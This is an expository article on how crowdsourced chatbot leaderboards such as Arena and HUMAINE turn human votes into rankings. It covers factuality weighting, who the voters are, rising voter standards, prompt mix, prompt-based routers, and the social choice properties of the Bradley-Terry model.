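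The argument is strong for questions of taste and clarity, because the voter can see everything that matters on the screen. It is much weaker for the cake pan question, where the user presumably wanted the correct size but voted for the wrong one because they didn't know which was right. People often ask a chatbot about something because they can't judge the answer themselves, and Arena collects their vote before they have had a chance to find out whether the answer was correct.

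Arena has accepted part of this criticism. When it introduced an optional factuality ranking on 14 July 2026, it wrote that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy because checking claims by hand is slow. For the new ranking, Arena takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims that a web search could settle. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average wins. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties if they are mostly true and loses if they are mostly false. Arena then fits a single set of Bradley-Terry scores to the human votes and the factual results, giving the factual results a weight of 25%.

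The agents checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. In ordinary text battles, 87% of the claims were true and the average answer contained five. If errors occurred independently, about half of all five-claim answers would contain no errors. Models that voters preferred tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak, and most of the top models lost points as the weight on facts increased. Claude and Gemini models tended to fall or stay level, while OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models tended to rise or stay level.

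A weak correlation between rank and accuracy across models means that a high place in the ordinary ranking is poor evidence of accuracy. It doesn't show how often voters miss errors in individual battles. A very cautious model, for example, can be accurate and unpopular because it declines to answer.

Arena still thinks style should count, since a chat model has to communicate well. Style control accounts for formatting because it might hide mistakes, whereas the factuality ranking checks for mistakes directly. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that the company doesn't rank on facts alone because the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make none. Arena gave factuality a weight of 25%, which it considered enough to keep inaccurate models from the top. Users can't yet set their own weight.

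## Who votes, and how their standards change

The Bradley-Terry formula has a score for each model but no term for the voter. If model A has a 60% chance of beating model B, the formula applies that chance to every voter, whether a retired teacher or a software engineer. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an implicit assumption that all votes come from a generic or "average" person.

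A 60% win rate for chatbot A over chatbot B can mean that every voter chooses A six times out of ten, depending on the prompt and the answers, or that 60% of voters always prefer A and the other 40% always prefer B. If each person votes once, the two cases look the same in the records and produce the same scores, but in the second case A is the wrong choice for 40% of voters. Telling the cases apart requires repeated votes from the same people or some knowledge of who they are.

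### What is known of Arena's voters

Anyone can vote on Arena. Voters aren't paid, but they get free use of models that often cost money elsewhere. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" eager to try the latest models. The site received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, with spikes when it added models or updated the leaderboard, which fits this description. The audience has grown greatly since then and now spans 150 countries, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, so the description may be out of date.

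The best public evidence about individual voters is a log of battles that LMSYS released in August 2024. It identifies each voter only by a hash, a scrambled code that LMSYS derived from the voter's network address. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted 491,867 of these identifiers behind about 1.8 million votes. Because an identifier follows a device or a network rather than a person, everyone in a university library might share one, and somebody who votes at home and at work might have two.

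Visitors can vote more than once, and some vote far more than others. In the 1.26 million votes that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, or at least 55 each on average. The rest cast about 2.5 each. The 6% of identifiers that appeared over a month or longer cast 29% of the votes. The ranking therefore combines the views of many people who tried the site once or twice with those of a small group of regulars.

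The log doesn't record a voter's age, country, occupation or education, or whether the voter has a stake in the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell which groups are missing or compare Arena's voters with the general public. The votes Arena released in July 2025 don't even include the scrambled identifiers.

### HUMAINE's paid participants

Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid research, built a leaderboard called HUMAINE to address this problem. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 participants in the UK and the US, who compared 28 models. Prolific paid them £9 an hour, and the task typically took about 15 minutes.

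The researchers set quotas for 22 groups. In both the US and the UK, they recruited three age groups (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over) and four ethnic groups. They also recruited Democrats, Republicans and independents in the US, and supporters of five parties in the UK. One person could belong to several groups and take part once for each.

Participants chose their own topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. They had to send at least three messages, and the median conversation had six turns, compared with an average of 1.3 on Arena in early 2024. An AI model checked for lazy or repetitive messages, and the researchers removed the fewer than 1.6% of participants who received three warnings.

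Each participant then gave five verdicts. Four were on task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth was on the overall winner. The researchers had chosen the four specific questions after a pilot study in which 514 people rated models on 30 qualities, many of which measured nearly the same thing.

To turn the verdicts into scores, Petrova and colleagues used a version of Davidson's model for ties and let a model's score depend on the voter:

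score for this voter = baseline + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments combined on the same scale as a single adjustment. The researchers estimated all the adjustments from the pooled votes, using a method that pulls them towards zero when the evidence for a difference is weak. For the main ranking, they replaced each voter's adjustments with an average weighted by each group's share of the population in census data. This step can change which model wins, because the ranking depends on the mix of voters.

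### Which groups disagreed

Age made the largest difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 or over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

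Chance accounts for some of this movement, because many models in the lower part of the list had nearly the same score. But the groups were similar in size, with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons each, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why age moved the ranks about twice as far as ethnicity or politics.

Older participants also declared more ties. Ties for the overall winner rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest, and ties on task performance rose from 32% to 39%. Participants declared ties on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons. The models may be about equally safe, or an ordinary chat about football or dinner may give people nothing to judge safety by.

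The models' ranking also changed with the question asked. Grok 3 came second for task performance but eighth for communication style. Magistral Medium came second for the flow of the conversation, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust. On Arena, a single vote has to cover all of these qualities.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both HUMAINE and Arena, and Petrova and colleagues put the probability that it was really the best of the 28 models at 95.6%. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an account of the first results, says that differences between groups were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

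Further down, the two lists differ considerably. HUMAINE's runner-up was the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, followed by a close group that included Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3. In the Arena votes that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* analyses, the top five were three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3. Neither DeepSeek V3 nor Magistral Medium was in the top ten of the example that Arena published from the same release. OpenAI's models did worse on HUMAINE, and its first release led to the Tom's Guide headline *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th*.

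These differences can't be attributed to the voters alone. HUMAINE's conversations were longer, its list of models was different, and 71.5% of its participants' conversations were requests for information, while 2.4% were requests for technical help. To isolate the effect of the voters, researchers would have to show both crowds the same answers.

### Small differences that move a ranking

Later results suggest that demographic groups are poor predictors of how individuals judge models. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and votes up to June 2026, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. Even so, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three or four places higher on average in the US than in the UK, while the reverse was true of Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models.

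Both findings can be true. Suppose 52% of Americans prefer A to B, but only 48% of Britons do. Knowing a voter's country raises the accuracy of guessing their choice only from 50% to 52%. Yet A leads B by 14 Elo points in the US and trails by 14 in the UK, which could easily move a model several places where ratings are close.

People did tend to repeat their way of judging. In about 42% of decisive votes, the winner was ahead or level on every specific question, with at most one tie. In 41%, the participant based the choice on some of the questions and rated the others as ties. In the remaining 17%, the participant chose an answer they had judged worse on at least one question. People who had judged in one of these ways once were 2.7 times as likely as chance to do so again. But their history did not help Prolific predict which answer they would choose. The best predictions from a conversation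 were right about 66% of the time, and adding information about the person hardly improved them.

Given these findings, the "average voter" is a better approximation than the age differences alone suggest, at least for ordinary conversations in two countries. The remaining third of choices isn't necessarily random. Prolific has not yet asked people to judge the same answers twice, so it can't tell whether those choices reflect stable personal tastes or passing whims.

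### Recruited voters and volunteers

Because Prolific knows who its participants are, it can measure how far groups differ, find out whose views are missing and adjust for them. It can also require participants to have a proper conversation and ask them several questions about it. But its sample is not random, because people who sign up for paid online studies have also selected themselves. Census weights correct only for the traits the researchers recorded, and a 60-year-old who takes online surveys may judge chatbots differently from one who doesn't. Small groups are another problem, since only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK. Prolific sells access to participants like these, so it has a commercial interest in the case against open voting.

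Scale Labs reports that software engineers and non-experts voting on Scale AI's competing leaderboard preferred different families of models for coding tasks. But the two groups also asked different questions, with engineers asking more about infrastructure and security. Their preferences may therefore differ because of their prompts rather than their taste.

Volunteers have advantages of their own. A person who comes to Arena with a broken script wants it fixed, while a paid participant may choose a topic only because the study requires one. Arena also collects far more votes, from many more countries. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* says its pool now extends to the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and North Africa, but the core of HUMAINE is still British and American. Researchers can also use Arena's records to check whether the judges changed, because volunteers kept voting on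 many of the same models for months.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed the model, but the users may also have come to expect more. These two explanations are hard to separate in ordinary use, but Chen and colleagues did so by studying only models that had stayed the same.

The study included only dated versions that companies promise not to alter and open models whose published parameters are fixed. It excluded names such as "gemini-pro" that can refer to a changing product. The resulting data set had 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters didn't know which models they were judging, so a model's fading reputation couldn't affect their verdicts.

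For each pair, Chen and colleagues estimated

chance of a "both are bad" vote = the pair's own baseline + β × months since May 2023

The arrival of better models would lower the share of "both are bad" votes even if voters' standards stayed the same. The separate baselines keep this effect out of β, which measures only how verdicts on the same two models changed over time.

| Verdict on unchanged pairs | Average, whole period | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
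|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

The increase also appears without a regression. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes between May and October 2023 and at least 50 more between February and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for all fourteen, and the overall share of such votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

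The direction of the trend is more certain than its exact rate. Of the votes, 92% are from 2024, and half are on pairs that Arena had shown for about two months or less. The long-term trend therefore comes from joining many short, overlapping records. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the increase was 1.10 points a month.

Across the whole site, models improved but voters became harsher, so the share of battles in which voters called both answers bad barely changed. It was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

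### The same voters and the newcomers

The trend persists when researchers compare each voter only with themselves, so it probably can't be fully explained by enthusiasts voting first and sceptics joining later. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month and found an increase of 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the increase was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate comes from only 11,642 votes and is much less precise.

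Newcomers also became harsher over time. For the same pair, a person's first recorded vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. They can't all have learned these standards on Arena, so they probably got them partly from using AI elsewhere.

This pattern fits the psychologist Harry Helson's theory of adaptation, in which people judge things against a reference level that shifts slowly with experience. Voters who met an unusually strong model in one battle were no harsher in the next, so the change seems gradual.

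### Could the prompts have become harder?

Even when voters are compared only with themselves, their prompts may have changed. Someone who asked for a limerick in 2023 might ask for help with a difficult programming problem in 2024, and two unchanged models would fail more often. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language of the prompt, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven labels related to difficulty. The increase fell only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. It was still 1.30 on easy English prompts with a single message, which is the strongest evidence against this explanation.

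The log has no text, however, and two prompts with the same labels can differ greatly in difficulty. The labels, prompt length and conversation length together explained only about 2% of the variation in verdicts on the same pair. Part of the increase may therefore come from harder prompts within each category. The researchers calculated that hidden differences would have to be very influential to explain all of it.

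New background instructions or answer-length limits that a company gives an unchanged model can't easily explain the results either. The increase was still 2.12 points a month for pairs of open models and 1.16 for pairs whose answers had stayed about the same length. Changes to Arena's website don't explain it, since the share also rose between changes.

Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining increase to the voters. Voters may now demand better answers, or they may read more closely and notice faults they would once have missed, but the votes can't show which.

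### Why relative votes held steady

Suppose a voter sees answers of quality a and b and accepts nothing below a threshold r. The voter clicks "both are bad" if a and b are both below r. The choice between the answers depends only on whether a is greater than b, not on r.

The stronger model's share of decisive votes can still change when voters become stricter, because their higher threshold removes some battles from the count. Suppose the stronger model wins 44 of 100 battles and the weaker one wins 22, with 19 ties and 15 votes of "both are bad". Voters then become stricter, and eight of the decisive votes turn into "both are bad". If those eight had favoured the stronger model by two to one, its share stays at 67%. If they had been evenly split, its share rises to 69%, and if the stronger model had won them all, it falls to 62%.

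On Arena, the stronger model's share held steady in 2024. The margin of error allows for a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over more than seven months, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The share was less stable in 2023, when it fell to as much as 9.4 points below its starting level before partly recovering, although there were few votes and few models at the time. The share is also an average, so opposite changes in different pairs of models could have cancelled out.

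Rising standards can still affect ratings if the method counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side, as Chen and colleagues do in their own ratings. In the example above, the stronger model starts with 61% of the points and a rating lead of 78. After standards rise, it still wins 67% of the decisive votes, but its share of the points falls to 59.7% and its rating lead to 68. The models stay in the same order but look closer together, even though neither they nor the voters' relative preferences have changed.

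The "both are bad" votes need a correction before anyone compares them across years. Chen and colleagues tested one on 18 unchanged models, 17 of which appeared to be getting significantly worse. For each model, they measured the monthly drift on pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that drift from its own results. The average increase in these votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A leaderboard could make a similar correction by keeping some old models in circulation as a fixed reference. It could also ask voters after each battle which answer is better and, separately, whether each is good enough.

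Nobody has shown whether standards kept rising after August 2024. Arena launched a new interface on 27 May 2025. Its data release from that year has no voter identifiers, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the same people became even stricter.

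## Which prompts the ranking rests on

Arena's visitors write the questions and judge the answers. The overall score averages over these questions, so each subject counts in proportion to how often people ask about it. These proportions, which nobody chose, can determine which of two models ranks higher.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its decisive votes against model B on casual questions, but only 40% on technical ones. If 80% of the prompts are casual, A's overall win rate is

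0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

which gives it a 42-point lead. If only 20% are casual, A wins 44% and trails by 42 points, although neither the models nor the voters' tastes have changed. Smaller shifts matter too. If the mix goes from 50:50 to 60:40 in favour of casual questions, A moves from level to 14 points ahead.

Arena reweights its votes so that frequently shown pairs of models don't dominate the scores, but it doesn't reweight subjects, and the right weights for them are hard to determine. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 580,000 prompts from Scale AI's competing platform and found that people in science and engineering mainly wanted problems solved, while lawyers often wanted documents drafted. An average score that suits one of these groups may therefore mislead the other.

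### What people ask

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the prompts that visitors entered between late May and late July 2025. About 26% involved code, 12% were creative writing and 7% were mathematics. LMArena classed 37% as hard. These categories overlap, so a hard programming question counts in two of them. Just over half were in English, and the rest were in over 100 other languages.

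*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used a language model to assign one topic to each of 123,566 English prompts from Arena's 2024 and 2025 releases.

| Topic | Share of English prompts |
|---|---|
| Seeking information | 38% |
| Writing | 19% |
| Practical guidance | 16% |
| Coding | 13% |
| Mathematics | 6.7% |
| Casual conversation | 3.9% |
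| Multimedia | 3.8% |

Their coding share is half of LMArena's. The periods and languages differ, and a prompt that contains code can have another main topic. LMArena's rule also counted some text that only looked like code, such as formatting marks, until Arena tightened it in October 2025.

The labels also affect apparent trends. LMArena reported a large fall in prompts that test instruction following, but said this came mostly from replacing the language model that labels prompts. The error rates on LMArena's test prompts imply that the old model put about twice as many of them in this category as the new one. They also imply that the new model labels about 20% more of them as hard, so some of the reported growth in hard prompts probably has the same cause.

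On a typical day, about 75% of prompts resembled none from earlier days, according to Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*. It compared prompts from 355,575 battles between May and December 2024, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Fewer than 1% of the prompts appeared in popular benchmarks. This makes it hard for a developer to prepare a model by having it memorize answers, but a new prompt can still be easy or of a kind that is already very common.

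Greetings such as "hi" made up 2.1% of the data before Arena removed the repeats. Other repeats came from people testing the models. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, many visitors asked how many r's are in "strawberry", a question that most models of the time got wrong. Some people also gave the same prompt to several pairs of models in a row. Excluding a user's repeats on the same day raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%.

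A prompt can also include another model's answer, because when a visitor continues after voting, both models in the next round receive the chosen answer as part of the conversation. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's data came from these later rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in them and Gemini models did worse, though less so when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model. The share of visitors who keep chatting therefore also affects the ranking.

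Arena can change the mix of prompts without any change in what people want. In May 2026, it began counting votes from battles that start in direct chats, and the prompts shifted towards longer and harder requests, coding and instruction following. The extra votes narrowed the confidence intervals, but the intervals don't account for changes in the mix of prompts.

### Separate rankings and their cost

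The simplest remedy is to fit the Bradley-Terry model separately to the votes in each category. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* announced one such ranking in May 2024. In November 2025, Arena added eight rankings for occupational fields, including medicine, law and government, and business and finance. According to Arena, its leaderboards covered dozens of categories by April 2026.

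With category rankings, a programmer can now ignore votes on poems, but each category still combines different kinds of prompts. The coding ranking, for example, averages over web pages, database queries and homework exercises in whatever proportions visitors submit them.

Narrower categories also have fewer votes. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so a quarter of the votes gives an interval twice as wide. The table shows the approximate effect for a model with 10,000 decisive votes, assuming its prompts follow the general mix and its opponents are equally strong and have known ratings.

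| Ranking | Share of prompts | Votes | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 100% | 10,000 | ±7 points |
| Hard prompts | 37.3% | 3,730 | ±11 points |
| Coding | 25.8% | 2,580 | ±13 points |
| Creative writing | 11.7% | 1,170 | ±20 points |
| Mathematics | 6.9% | 690 | ±26 points |
| Expert prompts | 5.5% | 550 | ±29 points |
| SQL (database queries) | 0.6% | 60 | ±88 points |

The SQL example comes from *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that a stable ranking of models on SQL needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Since 0.6% of prompts are about SQL, Arena would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes on all subjects to get that many, which Frick and colleagues expected to take months. A ranking for one particular kind of SQL query would take even longer.

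### Arena Expert

The hard category includes about a third of all prompts, so it doesn't isolate the most demanding ones. In November 2025, Arena introduced a stricter selection called Arena Expert, which keeps only the 5.5% of prompts that best meet its criteria of specificity and depth of reasoning.

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the general and expert ratings of 139 models in December 2025, with style control applied. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 had similar general ratings, 1460 and 1465, but their expert ratings were 1545 and 1440. Grok's expected score against Claude was therefore 51% in the general ranking and 35% on expert prompts.

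LMArena calls the difference between a model's two ratings its expert advantage. The median was +15 for models that reason at length before answering and −9 for the others. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because many models in the second group were older. Clear exceptions included OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, at −11. The ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest advantage, +85, while the version that reasons at length had +52.

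Claude Opus 4.5 had joined the text leaderboard five days before the date of these data. If it had 5,000 votes by then, about 275 would have been on expert prompts, giving its expert rating a margin of error of about 41 points. An error of that size is too small to explain the whole 105-point gap with Grok, but it could easily explain the difference between the two versions of Claude.

LMArena attributes the sharper separation to experts' higher standards. However, it selects the prompts by their content and does not check who wrote them, so a student who pastes in a question from a graduate course can count as an expert. The separation may instead arise because harder prompts reveal more of the difference in ability between models.

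### Predicting a leaderboard from a prompt

Frick and colleagues avoid dividing the votes by training a language model to predict a separate set of Bradley-Terry scores for each prompt. Under their method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, the log-odds of A beating B on prompt z are

A's score for z − B's score for z

The ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which each chat model's score is the same for every prompt. To make the scores vary by prompt, the researchers replaced the final layer of small language models, which normally predicts the next fragment of text, with one that scores each of 130 chat models. They then trained the modified models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. Scores for a question about joining two database tables can be based partly on votes for similar questions, so that question doesn't need thousands of votes of its own.

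One version also uses the "both are bad" votes by adding an imaginary bad model of fixed strength 1. If two real models have strengths a and b on a prompt, the chance that the voter rejects both is 1 / (1 + a + b). Two models of strength 1 would both be rejected a third of the time, and two of strength 4 a ninth of the time. The scores therefore give some information about absolute quality, unlike ordinary Bradley-Terry scores.

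Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on 41,507 votes kept out of training, using log loss, which penalizes a method for giving a low probability to what the voter chose. The overall leaderboard did somewhat better than assigning every outcome the same probability, and the best version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard beat the overall leaderboard by a margin several times larger. The method can also combine its predictions for many prompts into one ranking. For Chinese prompts and for mathematics, a ranking built from 100 to 250 prompts came close to one based on thousands of votes.

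The predictions show differences between models that the overall score averages out. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini should clearly beat an early version of GPT-4o at arithmetic but lose to it at writing a suspenseful horror story. A program called a router can use such predictions to send each prompt to the model most likely to win. In January 2025, Frick and colleagues entered four routers on Arena, each choosing among 34 models, and collected 8,616 votes. All four outscored the best single model. The top router led that model by 25 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 54%.

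That lead may be slightly too large, because it comes from the best of four routers, and the researchers thought that router had been lucky. But the test used new votes from real users, and the routers' advantage was larger in their weakest categories. A router also beat every model in its pool on LiveBench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers. In February 2026, Arena released its own router, Max, based on more than 5 million votes.

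### Can five rankings replace one?

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (May 2026) proposes publishing a small set of rankings instead of one. The researchers divided 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties by language, language family, task, and combinations of these, such as Portuguese creative writing. They fitted a ranking to every group with at least 50 votes, producing 389 rankings including the overall one. They then used an algorithm to look for a few rankings that together fitted as many decisive votes as possible.

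The researchers say a ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winner at least a certain chance of winning. With the threshold at 65%, the overall ranking covered 21% of the votes, and a set of five rankings covered more than 96%. The researchers conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

The 96% is much less impressive than it looks, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings fits it. Five random rankings would cover about 97% of votes if each were spread out enough to give one side at least a 65% chance of winning in almost every pair. Each would fit about half the votes by luck, so all five would miss only about one vote in 32.

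Scores tend to be very spread out in rankings based on small groups of votes. With fifty votes among 52 models, each model has about two battles on average, and one that wins both can get a very high score. The five chosen rankings came from Thai prompts, Dutch creative prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian questions requiring specialist knowledge. None came from English prompts, although about half of the votes did. There is no obvious reason why a ranking from Romanian prompts should describe an English speaker's taste, even if it happens to fit that person's vote.

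The researchers also measured the rankings' coverage on the same votes they had used to fit them. A fairer test would be to choose a ranking based on the language and task, before looking at the verdict, and then see how well it predicts votes left out of the fitting.

Their other evidence is also weaker than it sounds. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair of models (the abstract gives nearly two-thirds). But 72% would also cancel if everyone had the same 64% chance of preferring one model, because 36 votes in every 100 would go to the other model and cancel 36 of the majority's. They also equate a 50-point rating gap with a 53% chance of winning, while Arena's formula gives 57%.

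Language may still matter a great deal. The five leading models moved between 5 and 14 places on average in the rankings for individual language families. Grok 4, third overall, came last of 52 in the family that includes Arabic and Hausa. But some families have so few votes that real differences are hard to tell from noise. The researchers have stronger evidence that the overall ranking is a poor guide to which answer a particular person will prefer, since it gave the winner a chance of 70% or more in only about a tenth of votes.

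### Choosing for the prompt or the person

Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much users would gain from a model chosen for their prompt, their tastes or both. They used 128,317 English battles to estimate how voters value accuracy, 13 style features and the model itself, and how much these preferences vary. An AI judge scored the accuracy of each answer.

Accuracy mattered most. All else equal, an average user would prefer an answer scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy to one scored 3 in 73% of cases. Tastes in style varied widely. A table helped an answer on average, but an estimated 42% of users would prefer the same answer without one, and 46% disliked emoji.

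The researchers then collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts and simulated 1,000 users with different tastes. They compared several ways of choosing an answer against a baseline that always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model on average.

| What the router knows | Predicted win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| The prompt and all ten answers | 54% |
| The prompt, all ten answers and the user's tastes | 65% |
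| Only the prompt, before any model has answered | 50% |
| The prompt and 40 of the user's past choices, before any model has answered | 54% |

A router that chooses by prompt alone gains little, even when it can see every answer. It gains slightly more, 56%, from ten Gemini answers than from ten different models' answers, so much of the benefit comes from picking a good answer rather than a more suitable model. Different models help when the router knows the person, and its choice from ten models then beats its choice from ten Gemini answers 55% of the time.

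The 50% result for choosing a model before any has answered seems to conflict with the success of Prompt-to-Leaderboard. Frick and colleagues had far more votes for training and 34 models to choose from, and they tested their routers on real users. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that much of their shortfall came from their forecasts. The test on real users is better evidence that prompts alone can guide the choice, though its gain was also small.

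The 65% is less certain because no real user voted on the routers' choices. The public data link few votes to the same person, so Fradkin and colleagues could not separate lasting differences between people from battle-to-battle changes in one person's taste. They assumed each simulated user's tastes stayed the same. Prolific found that people's past judgments did not help predict which answer they would choose, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. If much of the variation is temporary, a router that learns from a person's history will gain less than the simulation predicts.

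## The ranking as an election

If all voters agreed about which chat models were better, any sensible way of adding up their votes would give the same order. When they disagree, the order depends on how much weight the formula gives each group's preferences, so choosing a formula means choosing those weights, even unintentionally. Scholars in social choice theory, the study of voting rules, have compared such formulas since the eighteenth century, and one of the oldest matches the Bradley-Terry model.

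### The Borda count inside Bradley-Terry

Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival the voter places below it. A candidate's share of the possible points equals its average share of the votes in one-on-one contests with the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the candidates in the same order as the Borda count.

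The proof relies on the fact that the best-fitting scores make each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. Suppose every pair of models has the same number of votes, and model A has won more votes in total than model B. If A's score were no higher than B's, the formula would predict no more wins for A than for B, so expected and actual wins could not be equal for both models. A must therefore have the higher score.

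The theorem assumes that there are unlimited votes, equally many on each pair of models, and that each model can be given any score. For example, suppose that 60 of 100 voters rank model X first, Y second and Z third, and the other 40 rank Y first, Z second and X third.

| | Votes against X | Votes against Y | Votes against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
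| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

X is the first choice of 60% of voters, so it beats each of the others by a majority. But Y has the highest average win rate, and the Bradley-Terry fit puts Y 53 points above X. The scores predict that Y will win 58% of its battles against X, although it wins only 40%.

The result depends on how often each pair meets. If X and Y met twice as often as the other pairs, the unweighted fit would rate them equally, and if they met more often than that, X would lead. Arena gives the same total weight to every pair that has met, which brings the ranking closer to the Borda count than the raw votes would. The match is still not exact, because some pairs of models have never met and style control adds other terms to the fit.

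### What the Borda count rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the data used for the fit. Examples include the voter's identity, the purpose of the request, and the standard the voter applies. The electorate is therefore made up of combinations of people and situations. A programmer who prefers one model for code and another for condolence letters votes for both.

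If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every model, Bradley-Terry ranks the models by their average value to users. The ranking can differ from this order when some people care much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20.

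No other formula can reliably fix this using comparisons alone, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited votes of this kind don't contain enough information to recover the order of average values. The Borda count in effect replaces each voter's strength of feeling with the model's percentile in that voter's ranking. On a list of 100 models, a drop from first to second in a voter's ranking lowers a model's score as much as a drop from 50th to 51st. This limits the influence of a few people with extreme opinions, but it also discounts the low-income students' real need.

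### Majorities, clones and unanimous votes

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties a good rule should have. Majority consistency requires that an option win if more than half of the voters rank it first. Pairwise majority consistency is more demanding. If the options can be ordered so that each one beats every option below it by a majority, the rule must return that order. In the example that order is X, Y, Z, so the Bradley-Terry result of Y, X, Z violates both axioms.

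These violations are not necessarily a defect. Y is everyone's first or second choice, while X comes last for 40% of voters, so someone choosing one model for a whole office might reasonably prefer Y. Under the Borda count, a model that beats every other by a majority can lose first place but can never come last, because its average is above 50%.

The example also violates independence of clones, the principle that adding a close substitute for one option should not change how the others compare. Y and Z are clones because every voter ranks them next to each other. Without Z, X leads Y by 70 points. Adding Z puts Y ahead, because Y wins all of its battles against Z and X wins only 60%. Real near-copies are less extreme, but Bakshi and colleagues found that battles between them are more one-sided than their scores imply. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points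 out that companies have a reason to add models to the list because the ranking depends on which other candidates are included.

The Borda count does satisfy Pareto optimality, which requires one option to rank above another if every voter prefers it. Arena can give each model whatever score fits best, so its ranking shares this guarantee to the extent that it matches the Borda count. A reward model has less freedom because it must also score answers that nobody has voted on, so it calculates each score from features of the answer.

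*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest kind of reward model, a linear function that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It proves that fitting this function with Bradley-Terry, or with any of a broad class of similar methods, can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. An answer that every voter prefers to another can still get the lower score, even if the developers know every voter's complete ranking.

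In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain how this can happen using an example with one voter. Suppose the voter cares about two features, detail and accuracy, and values a unit of detail at 0.2 and a unit of accuracy at 1.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Q | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
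| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The voter prefers P to Q and Q to R. If the fit has a limited total weight to divide between the features, it puts almost all of it on detail, because two of the three comparisons involve P's large lead in detail. Q then scores slightly below R, even though the only voter prefers Q. When several voters disagree, no explicit limit is necessary, because large weights fit the opposing votes very badly.

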